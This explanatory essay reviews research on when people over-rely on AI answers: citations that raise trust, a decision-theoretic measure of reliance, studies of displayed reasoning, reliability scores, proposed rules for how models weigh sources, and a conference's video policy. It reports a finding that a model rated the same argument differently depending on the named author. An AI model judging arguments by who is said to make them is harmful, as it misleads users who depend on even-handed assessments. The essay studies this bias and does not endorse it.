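The presence of a citation is a poor reason to rely on an AI's answer without checking it. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answer. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to check more carefully when a tool fails more often at the task, and to check every reference that a general chatbot generates. The same advice seems right for lawyers, who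 also need to read the cited case, since a real case may not support the claim.

Clark and colleagues suggest letting users set, on a scale from 0 to 1, how a chatbot trades false answers against missing ones. This setting would in effect give the chatbot the ratio of L to G. But users would have to change it from one question to the next, since the right setting for a question about pancakes would be wrong for one about medicines.

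### Measuring over-reliance

Researchers have usually called reliance appropriate when people accept an AI's right recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that this definition leads to contradictions. People who use an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition find that most mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people rely on it too much.

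Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal Bayesian who sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's recommendation, and chooses between the two answers. A person's reliance level is how often she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her initial answer. She over-relies if her level is higher than the ideal Bayesian's.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no diagnoses made from scans, so the doctor is right whenever the AI is wrong. The AI is right about 90% of the 60 clear scans but only 30% of the 40 blurred ones.

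- Always following the AI gives 54 + 12 = 66 right diagnoses, and never following it gives 34. The better of these, 66, is the baseline.
- The ideal Bayesian follows the AI on the clear scans and the doctor on the blurred ones, and gets 54 + 28 = 82 right.
- The real doctor follows the AI on 55 clear scans and 15 blurred ones, and gets 72 right.

The doctor over-relies on the AI, following it 70 times instead of 60. To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues calculate the best result anyone could get by following the AI exactly 70 times. Here that means following it on all the clear scans and ten blurred ones, which gives 78 right diagnoses. So four of the doctor's ten lost diagnoses come from following the AI too often (reliance loss), and six come from following it on the wrong scans (discrimination loss). Dividing each number by the 16-diagnosis gap between the ideal and the baseline gives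 losses of 0.25 and 0.375.

Even the ideal Bayesian accepts six wrong recommendations, because nothing in those clear scans shows that the AI is mistaken. Under the usual definition, accepting them would count as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments from before ChatGPT. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than an ideal Bayesian would have, but this only slightly worsened their performance. Following it on the wrong questions did much more harm. Telling them to trust the AI less would have helped less than showing them where it tends to fail. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal Bayesian gained little from their opinions. That experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

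### What makes people defer?

Many chatbots now display their reasoning, or a summary of it, which might help users see where an answer went wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by asking high school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half the answers were wrong, and each group of 25 people saw different material alongside the answers.

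| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. This result doesn't support their conclusion that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The conclusion fits the results for the one-sided argument better. Only showing arguments both for and against noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, by about seven in every hundred, and the groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

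A larger experiment gives better evidence that visible reasoning can do harm. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people each decide which job candidates to hire, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's recommendation. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which mattered more than any other factor, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Participants therefore had information the AI lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, but here it was relevant to every decision.

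Participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of these later decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw long reasoning. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Part of this difference may be because people who saw reasoning were already slightly more accurate in the first half. Still, those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often even when they knew it lacked the most important fact.

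Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues offer an explanation in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), though they didn't run an experiment. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem to think, so people begin to see deferring to it as an option. But people don't defer to everything that thinks. They wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a dose, for example. They defer when they also believe that the system is more capable than they are. On this account, visible reasoning need not increase deference, which fits the mixed results.

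Lack and colleagues go too far when they recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. A user who can follow an argument can check it, as mathematicians do with AI proofs. In Palod's experiment, a balanced set of arguments may have helped even people who couldn't solve the problems. The advice makes more sense when users can't judge the reasons and the system gives only reasons that support its answer.

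The subject also matters. For *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 102 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI or a person in 30 imagined situations, some factual and some social. They analysed the choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts between two boundaries and moves unevenly until it reaches one of them. A starting point nearer one boundary represents a bias, boundaries further apart represent more caution, and the drift rate is the average speed and direction of movement.

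The starting point was almost exactly in the middle, so in the model the students began with no general preference for the AI or the person. The drift rate averaged −1.26 for factual questions, towards the AI, and 0.70 for social ones, towards the person. In the model, then, the students formed a preference as they considered the situation, and did so faster for factual questions. But "evidence" here means whatever influenced their choices, since nobody told them how accurate either source was. They also chose only whom to consult, not whether to check the answer. The AI always appeared on the left of the screen, which could have affected the choices but can't explain why they differed between factual and social questions.

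In the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check an AI's answers, as the expected-value rule recommends. But the survey also found that people did not check consistently. Tone can mislead people too, since participants in *The Decision to Verify* agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warmer.

### Rules for the system

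Developers could make it easier to decide when to rely on an AI system by having it report how reliable its answers are. Some philosophers argue that a system needs to be reliable and to communicate how reliable it is, but doesn't need to be morally trustworthy. Someone might let her partner cut her hair for the first time because she trusts him to be careful, and this moral trust makes up for his lack of a track record. A program tested on thousands of known cases already has a track record, and moral trustworthiness wouldn't make its predictions more accurate. On this view, a program that uses a phone call to social services to estimate the risk to a child should give the social worker both the risk and a measure of how reliable that estimate is.

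This argument, however, covers only systems that someone has tested against known answers. People ask general chatbots many questions on which nobody has tested them, so the chatbots often lack the track record that was supposed to make trust unnecessary. Users then depend on developers and testers to be honest about where the system works, which means placing moral trust in those people, even if not in the machine.

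A reliability score may also help less than people hope. According to Palod and colleagues, an experiment published in 2020 found that displaying confidence scores calibrated people's trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. However, a calibrated score for each answer is the p a user needs to decide what to check, even if it doesn't show whether that particular answer is right.

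Two proposals from 2026 go further and would set rules for how AI systems form and present beliefs. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) starts from evidence that models rate the same argument differently depending on the author named. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average score of 0.36 out of 1 when Loi attributed it to CODEPINK, a peace group, and 0.64 when the named author was the College Republicans. It scored a civil-rights argument almost the same under either name.

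Loi still wants models to take some account of sources. If a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, its departure from its usual position may be evidence that the case is good. The proposed rules would therefore let models consider the source of a claim they can't verify, but openly and by the same standards for all sides. A model would also have to judge separately whether the source would plausibly say this, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is.

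If such rules were public, people could exploit them. Loi notes that speakers sometimes admit a weakness just to seem honest. Suppose a group argues against its apparent interests in 20% of cases when the claim is true and 2% when it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If it also stages such arguments 10% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, the ratio falls to about 2.4. Loi answers that models must judge each concession in context, but this relies heavily on the unstated judgement that the rules were meant to replace.

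In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss systems that will pursue knowledge largely on their own, for instance by running experiments or reporting news. They propose basing trust in such systems on three things people can verify: demonstrated competence, falsifiability and intellectually virtuous behaviour. They also want technical records of where information came from.

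The most serious problem with this proposal is that falsifiability protects people only if someone tries to show that the system is wrong. Suppose a million users receive the same answer, and each has a credence of 0.99 that it is right. Each would lose 100 units by relying on a wrong answer and 3 units by checking. The expected loss from relying on the answer is 1 unit, so each user should rely on it unchecked. But their total expected loss is a million units, and one shared check would use only 3, because the answer is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them. No individual has enough reason to do that check, so institutions need to organise some of the checking.

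### Explaining the paper on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying one way to do this. Its organisers explain in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, authors must therefore submit a video explaining their work. They may use AI, but the *Call for Papers* requires them to disclose any substantial use and take full responsibility for the contents. All authors must be human, and nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.

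The video rule mainly protects understanding rather than truth. A theorem is no less true if its authors can't explain it, and the written paper must still contain the full proof. But people come to a conference to learn why a result holds and what to try next, and they can't learn much from a speaker who doesn't know. The FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency has a lighter rule. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) allows authors to use AI-generated content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for it. Readers then know whom to hold responsible, but not whether the authors understand the content.

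A video of a talk is imperfect evidence that the speaker understands the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear and give the talk, but allow AI to help prepare the slides and organise the presentation. Suppose 95% of authors who understand their paper give a good talk, and AI coaching enables 60% of those who don't understand it to do the same. A good talk then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favour of understanding, while a poor talk has a ratio of 8 against it. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but difficult to arrange for so many papers.

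The public list for STOC 2027 shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the videos would last between 555 and about 830 hours in total. Reviewers don't have to watch them, so most of the work falls on authors. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher who enjoys making such videos, spent half a week on one for the 2026 conference (Huiberts 2026, *The STOC Video*). The 2027 organisers ask for less polish and accept a simple screen recording.

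The rule may also lead the conference to reject some good papers. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, which could penalise authors who understand their work but speak badly on camera or in English. Authors can ask for an exception, and the committee describes all these policies as experiments.
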